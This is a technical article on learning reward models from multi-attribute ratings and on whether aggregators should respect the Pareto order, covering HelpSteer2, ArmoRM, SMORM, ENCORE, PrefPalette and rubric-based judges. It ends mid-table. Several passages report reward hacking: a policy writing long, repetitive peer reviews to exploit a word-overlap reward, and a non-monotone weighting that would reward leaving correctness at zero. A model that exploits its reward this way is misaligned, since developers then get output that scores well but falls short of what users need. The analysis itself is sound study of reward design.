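# Learning reward models from multi-attribute human ratings, and whether they should respect the Pareto order

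## Attribute ratings, reward models and the Pareto order

A reward model scores outputs the way people would, and is mainly used to train language models. Dorka (2024), in *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF*, describes the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge answers to a set of prompts, developers fit a reward model to those judgements, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because otherwise it can drift into gibberish that scores well. Developers also use reward models to filter training data, keeping the highest-scoring answers from a large pool.

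A rater may give an overall rating, either by scoring an answer or by choosing between two. The rater may also score separate attributes, such as correctness or length. Hotel guests, for example, rate the rooms and the location as well as the stay, and peer reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, score a paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 alongside their overall recommendation. Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, use both cases to study how evaluators combine attribute scores into an overall score. A function that takes several attribute scores and returns one number is called an aggregator.

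It seems obvious that an aggregator should never score one option below another if the first is at least as good on every attribute. It is less clear whether enforcing this rule in a reward model is worthwhile when raters disagree, with each other or with their own earlier answers, about how much each attribute matters.

### Learning from comparisons and from ratings

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, links that choice to a hidden score for each answer. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the probability that the rater prefers the first answer is

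P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 3 gives it about 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as likely as possible, by minimising −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

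The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes no predicted choice. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) point out in *HelpSteer2* that an answer with reward 4 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer with reward 2 on another. They built the HelpSteer2 dataset at the chip company Nvidia, with about 21,000 answers that human raters scored from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They trained their reward models by regression, minimising the squared error between the predicted and actual ratings. The scores then keep the meaning of the rating scale, so a 4 for helpfulness means the same on every prompt.

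Converting ratings into comparisons discards information. For example, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* that a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 yields the same training label as a pair rated 2 and 3. More information is lost when there are several criteria. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that labels on each criterion determine which of two answers wins, but knowing the winner doesn't reveal which criteria it met.

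Ratings also lose information, because a five-level scale is coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released direct comparisons of the HelpSteer2 answers in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5 percent of cases.

The same work compared the two training methods on matched data using RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. Regression on helpfulness scored 93.0, and the best Bradley-Terry variant trained from scratch scored 92.7. A Bradley-Terry model initialized from the regression model scored 93.7. But RewardBench only compares answers to the same prompt, where the free offset does no harm. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, tested selection across prompts. They trained small reward models on HelpSteer2 pairs and used each one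 to select the top 30 percent of a pool of answers to many prompts. At the larger of their two model sizes, human raters had scored the answers selected with the regression model 0.18 points higher, on the 0 to 4 scale, than those selected with the Bradley-Terry model.

### Predicting attributes first and combining them second

Attribute ratings allow a two-stage design: a model predicts a score for each attribute, and an aggregator then turns those scores into one reward. ArmoRM, a reward model by Wang, Xiong and colleagues, uses this design. Its first stage is regression on attribute ratings. Its second stage freezes those predictions and uses the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons to learn non-negative weights that sum to one. The design is appealing partly because people can inspect the result. If 60 percent of an answer's reward comes from length and 40 percent from helpfulness, a developer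 can see the problem and change the weights.

A plain sum or average is still the default way to combine scores, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The paper studies rewards that come from rubrics, which are lists of criteria on which a language model judges each answer. It also shows that equal weights need not give criteria equal influence, because influence also depends on the scale of the scores. A criterion moves the total more when the judge scores answers that meet it far above answers that fail it. For one judge's raw scores, this gap averaged about 22 points, with a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

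A small example shows what the weights can and cannot do. Three answers have the following ratings on the HelpSteer2 scale:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Correctness | Reward with equal weights | Reward with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |

If helpfulness has weight w and correctness has weight 1 − w, then A scores 4 − w, B scores 3 and C scores 2 + 2w. A wins when w is below two thirds, as it is with equal weights, and C wins when w is above two thirds. At exactly two thirds A and C tie, so a rater with those weights has a trade-off, or rate of exchange, of two points of correctness for one point of helpfulness.

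A's lead over B is 1 − w. This is never negative for any permitted weight, and it is zero only at w = 1, where correctness has no weight.

### Dominance and monotone aggregators

The reason is that A is as helpful as B and more correct. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021), a study of optimisation with many goals, uses this definition. Dominance gives a partial ranking, called the Pareto order. It ranks A above B, but A and C are incomparable because each is ahead on one attribute. B and C are incomparable too.

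*Linear Monotone Preference Model*, Vojtáš's lecture slides on recommender systems, illustrates this with the decathlon. On the 100 metres and the shot put alone, Lobodin dominates both Nool and Dvorak, who are incomparable with each other. A competition needs a winner, so decathlon rules convert each result into points and add them up. The points tables are an aggregator that ranks pairs the Pareto order leaves incomparable.

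An aggregator respects the Pareto order if, whenever option A dominates option B, it scores A at least as high as B. This holds exactly when the aggregator is monotone, meaning that its output never falls when one attribute score rises and the others stay the same. An aggregator that respects the order must be monotone, because raising a single attribute score produces an option that dominates the original. Conversely, if A dominates B, B's scores can be raised to A's one attribute at a time. No step lowers a monotone aggregator's output, so it scores A at least as high as B.

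The rule allows ties. An aggregator that returns the lower of the two ratings scores A and B at 3 and C at 2, and it is monotone even though it ignores A's extra correctness. This aggregator is not a weighted sum. Weighted sums with non-negative weights are all monotone, but they are a small part of the monotone family, and their form imposes further constraints. Kitch and Shah observe that a weighted sum that ranks scores of (1, 2) above (2, 1) must also rank (2, 3) above (3, 2). A monotone aggregator may reverse the second ranking, which is right for a rater who cares about correctness until it is passable and about helpfulness after that.

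Kitch and Shah treat monotonicity as a minimal assumption. Other things equal, for example, a more novel paper should not be less likely to be accepted. Some work on reward models assumes less. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes only that attribute scores, taken together, correlate positively with preference, which allows reversals on individual pairs. Monotonicity fails for an attribute that has an ideal point, meaning a level that raters like best. Length often has one.

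### How few pairs the order ranks

Suppose two options have random scores on d independent attributes, with no exact ties. The first option is ahead on each attribute with probability one half, so it is ahead on all of them with probability 2^(−d). The same is true of the second option, so one of the two dominates the other with probability 2 × 2^(−d) = 2^(1−d), as Allmendinger and colleagues derive. This probability is one half for two attributes and one in sixteen for five, the number in HelpSteer2.

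This result holds for any continuous score distribution, because dominance depends only on which option ranks higher on each attribute. Jacobovic and Zuk (2022) make this point about results of this kind in *A correlation inequality for random points in a hypercube with some implications*.

Real ratings include ties, which make somewhat more pairs of answers comparable under the Pareto order. If raters used all five levels from 0 to 4 equally often, one answer would match or beat another on a given attribute with probability 0.6. With d attributes, the chance that one of two answers dominates the other would then be 2 × (0.6^d − 0.2^d), where the subtracted term removes identical answers. This is 64 percent for two attributes and about 15 percent for five.

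Correlation between attributes affects the share of comparable pairs far more, with positive correlation raising it and negative correlation lowering it. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943. If the two scores followed a joint normal distribution with that correlation, about 89 percent of random pairs would be comparable, compared with half if they were independent. An answer like C, very helpful but only half correct, must be rare in that dataset. Verbosity has a correlation of only 0.06 with helpfulness, so the Pareto order on those two attributes ranks hardly more pairs than it would under independence.

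With a long list of attributes, the Pareto order may thus rank few pairs of answers or quite a lot, depending on how much the attributes overlap. ArmoRM predicts nineteen attributes. If they were independent, one answer would dominate the other in about one of every 262,000 pairs, but Wang, Xiong and colleagues report that most of the nineteen correlate strongly with verbosity. Allmendinger and colleagues simulated problems with nearly independent objectives. Fewer than 5 percent of the possible solutions were undominated with two objectives, about half with seven, and more than 99 percent with twenty.

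### Unanimity is a different condition

"Pareto" has a second meaning in this literature, which is easily confused with the first. In voting theory, a rule is Pareto efficient if it never picks b when every voter prefers a to b. This condition, more plainly called unanimity, concerns agreement among people and does not involve attributes. Applied to raters, it requires the pooled ranking to put one option above another whenever every rater prefers it.

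Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, need both conditions. They assume that every reviewer has a monotone function from criteria scores to a recommendation, which is a condition across attributes. They also require that if one paper's recommendations, sorted from high to low, are better than another's, its pooled score is not lower. This is a condition across raters, although they use the word "dominates" for it as well. They prove that some standard ways of fitting the pooled function violate this second condition.

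The two conditions differ in the running example. If every rater gives helpfulness a weight of 0.8, all of them prefer C to A. Unanimity then requires the pooled ranking to rank C above A, while the Pareto order permits either ranking. For A and B, the conditions agree as long as every rater's preferences are monotone, since no rater then puts B above A. Otherwise they can conflict. If the second attribute were length instead of correctness, and every rater preferred B because A was too long, unanimity would require ranking B above A, which a monotone aggregator could not do.

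### Why inconsistent trade-offs make the question hard

Raters weigh attributes differently. Noothigattu and colleagues use the term "commensuration bias" for this in peer review, where weights vary between reviewers and contexts even under identical instructions. Kitch and Shah model each overall rating as f(x) + noise, where x is the set of attribute scores and f is the shared aggregator. The noise covers differences of opinion and the circumstances of the particular judgement.

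As long as each rater's preferences are monotone, the disagreement between raters appears on incomparable pairs. One rater prefers A to C, another prefers C to A, and both accept that A is at least as good as B. The Pareto constraint, which requires the aggregator to be monotone during fitting, therefore seems to apply only where raters agree. It doesn't determine whether A or C should get the higher reward.

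The separation fails when data are sparse. One rater might give helpfulness a weight of 0.4 and so prefer B (3.0) to C (2.8), while a second gives it 0.8 and prefers C (3.6) to A (3.2). Both would prefer A to B, but if nobody asks them to compare those two, the data contain only B over C and C over A. A reward model that fits both comparisons must then score B above A, contrary to both raters' preferences. The reversal comes from combining comparisons that reflect different trade-offs. A single rater whose weights shift from day to day could produce the same data.

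A Pareto constraint prevents the reversal of A and B, which both raters would have recognised as a mistake, but the constrained model fits neither of the choices they actually made. If A's score must be at least B's, then B's lead over C and C's lead over A cannot add up to more than zero, and the Bradley-Terry loss on these two comparisons is smallest when all three scores are equal.

Fuller data can make the constraint redundant. If both raters score all three answers by their own weights, the averages are 3.4 for A, 3.0 for B and 3.2 for C. An average of monotone functions is monotone, so A stays above B without the constraint. However, the averaged ranking of A, C, B matches neither rater's ranking. Dorka criticizes reward models for reducing divergent opinions to a single number in this way, and a monotone aggregator does not fix the problem. The constraint's value therefore depends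 on how often sparse or noisy comparisons produce false reversals, compared with how often raters really do prefer the dominated option.

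## How language-model reward models predict and combine attribute scores

Answers A, B and C already had ratings. A reward model is given only the text of an answer, so it must predict the ratings before an aggregator combines them, and either stage can cause the worse answer to be ranked first. A monotone aggregator respects the Pareto order of the predicted scores, so if the first stage wrongly rates B as more correct than A, that error carries over into the combined score.

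### Ratings from people and from AI

HelpSteer2 is one of the few public datasets in which people rated answers on several attributes. Its raters, hired through the data-labelling company Scale AI, agreed fairly well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.791 for helpfulness, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

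Agreement on comparisons was much lower at first, with a kappa of 0.489 for the raw preferences. Three to five raters rated both answers in each pair on the five attributes, then said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could reject both answers as invalid but could not declare a tie. The researchers kept the three most similar votes on each pair and dropped the 10 percent of pairs on which even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping another 22 percent, where the votes averaged out to roughly no preference, raised it to 0.878 and left 7,118 pairs.

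Agreement improved because the researchers deleted votes that disagreed with others. Some of the deleted votes were probably careless, but others may have come from raters who made different trade-offs between attributes. Such raters would disagree over incomparable answers such as A and C. Raters with monotone preferences would rarely disagree over A and B, so the filter probably leaves a dataset in which trade-offs matter less than they did to the original raters.

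UltraFeedback, released in 2023, is much larger. GPT-4 rated about 240,000 answers for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and gave each an overall score. Wang, Xiong and colleagues describe the ratings as having five levels in one passage and as running from 1 to 10 in another. They rescaled every rating to between 0 and 1 before training ArmoRM. Because GPT-4 was the only rater, agreement between raters can't be measured, and any bias it has affects the whole dataset.

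ArmoRM's nineteen attributes include ratings from UltraFeedback and from HelpSteer, the predecessor of HelpSteer2. Both datasets rate helpfulness, and HelpSteer's correctness is close to UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept the overlapping attributes separate because different judges had rated them under different instructions. This is reasonable for prediction, but it means the Pareto order can rank fewer pairs of answers. If one answer scores slightly higher on one version of helpfulness and slightly lower on the other, the order can't rank the two, even if the differences are only noise.

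It is unclear whether human ratings make better training data than AI ratings. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports RewardBench accuracy for small attribute models trained on either HelpSteer2, which has human ratings, or UltraFeedback, which has AI ratings. With Gemma 2B as the base model, accuracy was 55.8 percent for HelpSteer2 and 50.6 percent for UltraFeedback, which the paper cites in favour of human ratings. With the larger Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback did better, at 76.3 percent against 66.0 percent for HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback has about twelve times as many rated answers, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the kind of rater from that of the amount of data.

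### What attribute ratings add to comparisons

On matched data, regression on helpfulness ratings and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch performed almost equally well. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues also trained a regression model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes. It scored 92.4 on RewardBench, against 93.0 for the model trained on helpfulness alone. RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so the sampling error on each figure is about half a point and the gap could be due to chance. The other four attributes brought no visible gain in accuracy, and using them means choosing weights to combine five predictions into a ranking.

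The form of the Bradley-Terry loss made a larger difference. The usual loss ignores how strongly a rater preferred an answer, and it scored 91.5. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by the strength of the preference, m, which runs from 1 for "slightly better" to 3 for "much better":

loss = −m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

A strong preference then counts as much as three slight ones, and the score rose to 92.7. An older method, which requires the chosen answer to lead by a margin of m, scored 91.5. The researchers conclude that the choice between ratings and comparisons matters less than whether the loss uses all the information in the labels.

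Their best model began as a regression model, continued with this weighted loss, and led a public leaderboard of more than 140 reward models on 1 October 2024. It learned from ratings first and comparisons second. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* trains on both at once, in a method called SMORM. One language model turns each answer into a vector of features. A first output layer converts the vector into an overall score, s, and a second converts it into attribute scores, a. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

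−log σ(s_chosen − s_rejected), averaged over the comparisons, plus ‖a − ratings‖², averaged over the rated answers.

The comparisons and the ratings can come from different prompts, which is useful because comparisons are far easier to collect. Joint training improves both tasks through the shared features. With Mistral 7B, the attribute layer's RewardBench accuracy was 66.0 when trained on HelpSteer2 ratings alone and 79.9 when trained jointly with 40,000 comparisons.

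The paper also tested the overall score on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, two collections of comparisons not used in training. The models in the table below used Gemma 2B and learned from 400,000 comparisons in the Unified-Feedback collection. SMORM also learned from the HelpSteer2 ratings.

| Reward model | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry alone | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
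| Ensemble of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| GRM, which adds a text-generation loss | 73.8 | 79.6 | 73.4 |
| SMORM, overall score | 76.0 | 83.2 | 73.4 |

SMORM scores nearly ten points higher than the plain Bradley-Terry model on HHH-Alignment. On MT-Bench it scores about two points higher, and the ensemble scores slightly higher than SMORM, although the paper describes SMORM as consistently ahead. With only 40,000 comparisons, SMORM leads on all three sets, scoring 77.4 on HHH-Alignment (against 70.3 for Bradley-Terry alone) and 73.0 on MT-Bench (against 69.1). Attribute ratings therefore seem to help most when a model has to judge answers unlike those it trained on.

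They also made the reward harder to exploit. In one experiment, the researchers generated up to 405 answers per prompt, picked the one with the highest reward, and scored it with a larger "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The prompts came from a different source than the reward model's training data. As the number of answers grew, the gold scores of the answers GRM chose fell, while those of SMORM's choices rose. Training the overall and attribute models separately and averaging their outputs did worse than using the overall model alone, because the attribute model was too weak.

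None of this makes SMORM's overall score respect the Pareto order. The overall score comes from the answer's features and not from its attribute scores, so no aggregator connects the two. The paper does prove a link, under assumptions that include a positive correlation between attribute ratings and preference:

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε,

where c and ε are constants. A higher overall score therefore guarantees a higher floor under the average attribute score, but a higher floor isn't a higher score. If c and ε are both 1, an answer with an overall score of 3 may have an average attribute score of only 2, while an answer with an overall score of 2 may average 4 and be ahead on every attribute. SMORM can also use the plain mean of the predicted attributes as its reward. That version is monotone, but it treats verbosity and complexity as virtues on a par with correctness.

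### Fixed weights and their signs

The mean is the simplest fixed weighting. Any weighted sum is monotone if no weight is negative, but someone must choose the weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *ENCORE* that HelpSteer2's developers used a grid search, trying many combinations of weights and keeping the one that did best on the benchmark. Li and colleagues object that this risks leaking the test data into the model.

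A search over weights can also return negative ones unless its range excludes them. With a weight of 1 on helpfulness and −0.5 on verbosity, an answer rated 3 on both scores 1.5, while an equally helpful answer with a verbosity of 1 scores 2.5. This ranking reverses the Pareto order if more verbosity counts as better, and respects it if less does. Choosing a negative weight means treating less of the attribute as better. If raters prefer a middling length, neither a positive nor a negative weight is right.

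A negative weight can also be an accident of a small dataset. Taechoyotin and Acuna (*REMOR*, 2025) built a reward for AI-written peer reviews from nine measured features, such as the share of sentences that criticise the paper or suggest a solution, and fitted the weights to people's votes between pairs of reviews. An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit gave a weight of −0.74 to sentences with examples and −0.20 to criticism. They did not consider negative weights sensible, so they refitted the model with positive weights only.

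The constrained fit predicted the votes better, with an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy) of 0.55 compared with 0.43. This is only weak evidence for the Pareto constraint, because the constrained model also handled tied votes differently and the data had only 130 samples. The negative weight on criticism may also have reflected a real preference, since Taechoyotin and Acuna conclude that people do not favour criticism in reviews, despite guidelines that encourage it.

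The constraint did not produce a good reward either. After rescaling, a single feature, the word overlap between the review and the paper, received 8.67 of the total weight of 9. A language model trained on this reward wrote long, repetitive reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the reviews from a model trained with equal weights, a reward that was also monotone. They point out that word overlap should not be maximised, because a review with perfect overlap would have to repeat most of the paper.

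ENCORE sets its weights by formula. Li, Chen and colleagues had a language model, Llama 3 70B, rate answers in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, such as avoiding discrimination. For each rule they calculated the entropy of its ratings, H = −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers at each rating level. Entropy is zero when every answer gets the same rating and highest when all levels are equally common. Rules with higher entropy turned out to be worse at picking the answer that people preferred. The correlation across the ten rules was −0.93, and −0.96 on one of the two source datasets. ENCORE therefore gives rule k the weight

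wₖ = exp(−Hₖ/2) / Σⱼ exp(−Hⱼ/2).

A rule with an entropy of 0.5 gets about 1.7 times the weight of a rule whose ratings spread evenly over five levels, which has an entropy of about 1.61. Every weight is positive, so the aggregator is monotone, meaning that an improvement on any rule raises the score.

ENCORE scored 88.5 on RewardBench's safety tasks, compared with 85.5 for equal weights on the same predicted ratings. Accuracy rose most, from 79.4 to 91.9, on one of the five tasks, a set of requests that a model should not answer. It rose by two points or less on the other four. With another base model, ENCORE scored 83.1 and equal weights scored 77.7, but random weights also beat equal weights, scoring 80.6.

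The formula suits safety rules better than attributes in general. Safety violations matter a great deal, and because they are rare, their ratings have low entropy. But ENCORE would penalise a rule that uses all five levels equally often, even if it always gave the better answer the higher rating. Li, Chen and colleagues prove that if the weight of a "maximally entropic" rule starts near zero, it stays small throughout training. However, their proof assumes that such a rule doesn't rate correct answers above incorrect ones, which is a claim about accuracy that entropy alone does not establish.

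### Weights set by the prompt

With fixed weights, the attribute scores are combined in the same way for every prompt. Wang, Xiong and colleagues argue that safety should count heavily for prompts that could lead to a dangerous answer and hardly at all for requests for help with mathematics. ArmoRM therefore uses a gating network, a small neural network that computes the nineteen non-negative weights from the language model's internal representation of the prompt.

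The gate takes the prompt as its input and not the answer, so all answers to one prompt share the same weights. If gᵢ(x) is the weight of attribute i for prompt x, the difference in reward between two answers with scores a and b is

R(a) − R(b) = Σ gᵢ(x) × (aᵢ − bᵢ).

When answer a dominates answer b, no term in this sum is negative, so a never scores lower than b. This holds however complicated the gate is.

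The reward can violate the Pareto order across prompts. Suppose the gate puts all its weight on correctness for a history question and all of it on helpfulness for a request for travel tips. An answer to the history question that scores 4 for helpfulness and 2 for correctness gets a reward of 2. An answer to the travel request that scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness gets a reward of 3, although it is worse on both attributes. This matters when a developer filters answers to many prompts by a single reward threshold, but not when they pick the best of several answers to one prompt.

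ArmoRM also has a correction for length, and this breaks monotonicity even within a prompt. Because most of its attributes rise with verbosity, positive weights would reward long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity score, v, from each attribute score, rᵢ:

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢv.

Each λᵢ is chosen so that the corrected score is uncorrelated with verbosity across UltraFeedback. The reward then becomes Σ gᵢrᵢ − v × Σ gᵢλᵢ, where the second term acts as a negative weight on verbosity. If the λᵢ are large enough, this negative weight is larger than any positive weight verbosity already has.

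For example, if helpfulness has all the weight and its λ is 0.3, an answer with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.9 for verbosity gets 0.8 − 0.27 = 0.53. An answer with 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.4 for verbosity gets 0.7 − 0.12 = 0.58, so the less helpful answer gets the higher reward. ArmoRM is monotone in the corrected scores but not in the original ones, so whether it respects the Pareto order depends on which scores define the order. The correction also treats the whole link between length and quality as bias, even though some answers are longer because they contain more of what the user needs.

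ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench when it appeared in 2024. The Bradley-Terry model it started from scored 83.6, and a HelpSteer2 reward model more than forty times its size scored 89.3. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from the gate, since ArmoRM also trained on over half a million rated answers and about a million comparisons. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* reports that a jointly trained model of the same size, also with a gate, matched ArmoRM on a later version of the benchmark after training on about a sixteenth of the data. When Li, Chen and colleagues added a gate of ArmoRM's type to their own safety model, it scored 86.0, only half a point higher than with equal weights.

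### Weights that depend on the answer

If the gate uses the answer as well as the prompt, two answers to the same prompt can receive different weights, and the guarantee disappears. Take two new answers, D and E, again scored for helpfulness and correctness:

| Answer | Scores | Weights from the gate | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | (4, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| E | (3, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 |

D dominates E, and with any shared weights that sum to one, D would score exactly one point higher. But the gate puts the weight on D's weaker attribute and E's stronger one, so E scores higher. Every weight is non-negative, and a developer who inspected the weights for either answer alone would find nothing wrong.

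The source of the problem is visible in the rate at which the reward changes. If the reward is R(a) = Σ wⱼ(a)aⱼ, then raising attribute i changes it at the rate

∂R/∂aᵢ = wᵢ(a) + Σⱼ aⱼ × ∂wⱼ/∂aᵢ.

The first term is the direct benefit of a better score, and it cannot be negative. The second term comes from the shift in weights that the better score causes. It is negative when weight moves from high-scoring attributes to low-scoring ones, and it can be larger in size than the first term.

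Even a natural weighting rule can lower an answer's reward when one of its scores rises. Suppose a gate weights each attribute in proportion to its score, so that an answer's strongest qualities count most. An answer that scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness has all its weight on helpfulness and gets a reward of 4. Raising its correctness to 2 moves a third of the weight to correctness, and the reward falls to 4 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 3.33. Training a language model on this reward would teach it to leave correctness at zero.

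Some answer-dependent weights still produce a monotone reward. For example, a rule that puts all the weight on an answer's lowest score returns the minimum, which never falls when a score rises. But when weights depend on the answer, making them non-negative doesn't guarantee monotonicity, so the designer has to check the whole function.

*PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025), which models preferences on the discussion site Reddit, has weights of this kind. It uses nineteen attributes, nine for style, such as humour and politeness, and ten for basic human values, such as security and tradition. A large language model rewrote comments at different levels of one attribute while keeping the rest as constant as possible. Small models then learned to tell which of two versions had more of that attribute, so nobody had to give ratings on a numerical scale.

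An attention mechanism then computes a weight for each attribute from the post and the comment together, and uses these weights to average the small models' internal vectors rather than their scores. The result is added to a vector that represents the text itself, and a further layer turns the sum into a preference. During training, Li, Sclar and colleagues gradually switch off the attribute vectors so that the finished model can run without them. A comment could therefore score higher than another on all nineteen attributes and still get a lower reward. The paper does not discuss dominance, which would often make little sense for its attributes. For example, longer comments tended to do better in r/AskHistorians (the correlation between verbosity and preference was 0.12) and slightly worse in r/HighQualityGifs (−0.06).

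Across 45 Reddit communities, PrefPalette predicted which of two comments got more net votes 84.9 percent of the time. Its headline claim of a 46.6 percent improvement compares it with GPT-4o, which scored 57.9 percent without training on the communities. A fairer baseline is a standard reward model without attributes, which reached 80.9 percent, or 83.7 when it also received data on the timing of comments. Adding attribute scores to the comment's text raised the 83.7 to 84.0, and PrefPalette's way of combining attributes internally added another 0.9 points. On comments from a later period, the standard model fell to 56.2 percent. The model with timing data and the version with plain attribute scores both reached 68.0, and PrefPalette reached 69.3. Most of the improvement over the standard model therefore seems to have come from the timing data, and the attributes added just over a point.

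### The move to rubrics and AI judges

HelpSteer2 and ArmoRM, both from 2024, each use one list of attributes for every prompt. Much of the newer work instead uses rubrics, whose criteria can differ by prompt, and has an AI judge do the scoring. Fan and colleagues describe this as the open-ended counterpart to training on problems whose answers a program can check. Research has therefore shifted to writing better criteria, training better judges and improving how their judgements are combined.

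Rubrics suit the Pareto order better than general attributes do, because a designer can phrase each criterion so that meeting it is good. If a criterion asks whether an answer contains harmful content, the answer meets it when the judge correctly says no. Similarly, a limit such as "no more than 200 words" turns length into a criterion that an answer either meets or does not.

Fan and colleagues tested five ways of combining a judge's scores. Their judge answers yes or no to each criterion, and the raw score is the logarithm of its probability of yes minus the logarithm of its probability of no. The simplest method averages these raw scores. Two others first convert each score, one to a yes or no and the other to a probability between 0 and 1. A method called RLVR² compares responses on each criterion and fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results. Fan and colleagues' own method limits extreme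 scores.

The table shows the percentage of groups in which each method ordered all the answers correctly. The judges are Mistral 7B and Qwen3.6 27B, and the datasets are PointRubric and RubricHub-6.

| Method | Mistral, PointRubric | Mistral, RubricHub-6 | Qwen, PointRubric | Qwen, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
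| Probabilities | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| RLVR² | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Limited scores | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

All five methods are monotone in the judge's scores when they rank answers within one group, but their results differ widely. Counting yes-or-no verdicts does worst because it produces many ties, which are allowed under the Pareto order but don't help rank the answers. The choice of judge affects results more than the choice among the other four methods. Replacing Mistral with Qwen raised the raw-score result on RubricHub-6 by 22 points, while the best method improved on raw scores by about 5 points.

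The "right order" in this study ranks answers by how many criteria they truly meet. This count is itself an aggregator with equal weights, so the table shows how well each method recovers the count, which may not match what people would prefer.

To explain the errors, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between two answers into three parts. The first is the lead that the better answer would have if every criterion moved the judge's score by the same amount. The second comes from criteria that move the score by more or less than average, and the third is the judge's remaining error. Suppose that meeting criteria 1 and 2 adds 10 points each, meeting criterion 3 adds 25, and failing a criterion adds nothing. Averaged over the three criteria, an answer that meets only the first two gets 20/3, or 6.7. An answer that meets only the third gets 25/3, or 8.3, so it scores higher despite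 meeting fewer criteria. The first part of the difference is a 5-point lead for the answer that meets two criteria, and the second part lowers that by 6.7 points.

These two answers are incomparable. If the better answer met every criterion the other met, and at least one more, the first two parts would sum to the average gain from the extra criteria. That sum is positive as long as the judge generally scores met criteria above unmet ones, so only the judge's remaining error, and not uneven gains, can reverse a dominated pair. A Pareto constraint on the aggregator would not prevent such a reversal, because it applies to the judge's scores rather than to the criteria the answer actually meets.

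Limiting scores works on pairs like the one above. The method pools all scores in a group, splits them into a low and a high cluster, and takes the median of each. It then moves any score outside the range between the two medians to the nearer median. In the example, the range runs from 0 to 10, so the 25 becomes 10, and the first answer wins by 6.7 to 3.3. All answers in the group share the same range, so limiting the scores can create ties but cannot reverse a dominated pair.

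The method ordered pairs correctly more often than raw scores did in all four settings, but by less than one percentage point. It made a bigger difference in training. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on writing tasks with different rewards and had a critic model grade the results on a scale from 10 to 100. The untrained model scored 43.3. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, on probabilities to 48.5, and on limited scores to 52.2.

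They also compared equal weights with PointRubric's official importance weights and with weights from a small neural network. Relative to equal weights, the official weights lowered accuracy in four of the ten combinations of judge and method and left it unchanged in two, while the learned weights raised it in nine. The network takes the judge's scores for the whole group of answers at once and returns one positive weight per criterion. Because every answer in the group gets the same weights, an answer that dominates another still gets the higher combined score, and the reversal of D and E cannot occur.

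## Finding attributes where more is not always better

Non-negative weights stop a dominated answer from winning only if a higher score is better on every attribute. That is a safe assumption for correctness but not for length, since readers can find an answer too long or too short. Someone therefore has to decide which levels of each attribute are better before imposing a Pareto constraint, or the constraint can enforce the wrong ranking.

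### What the constraint does to length

Suppose answers score from 0 to 4 for length, as they do for verbosity in HelpSteer2, and a rater likes a length of 2 best. This rater values length at 4 − 2 × |length − 2| points and gives an overall rating equal to the average of correctness and length value. Five answers that all score 3 for correctness get these ratings:

| Length | Length value | Overall rating | Best fit that never falls with length |
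|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

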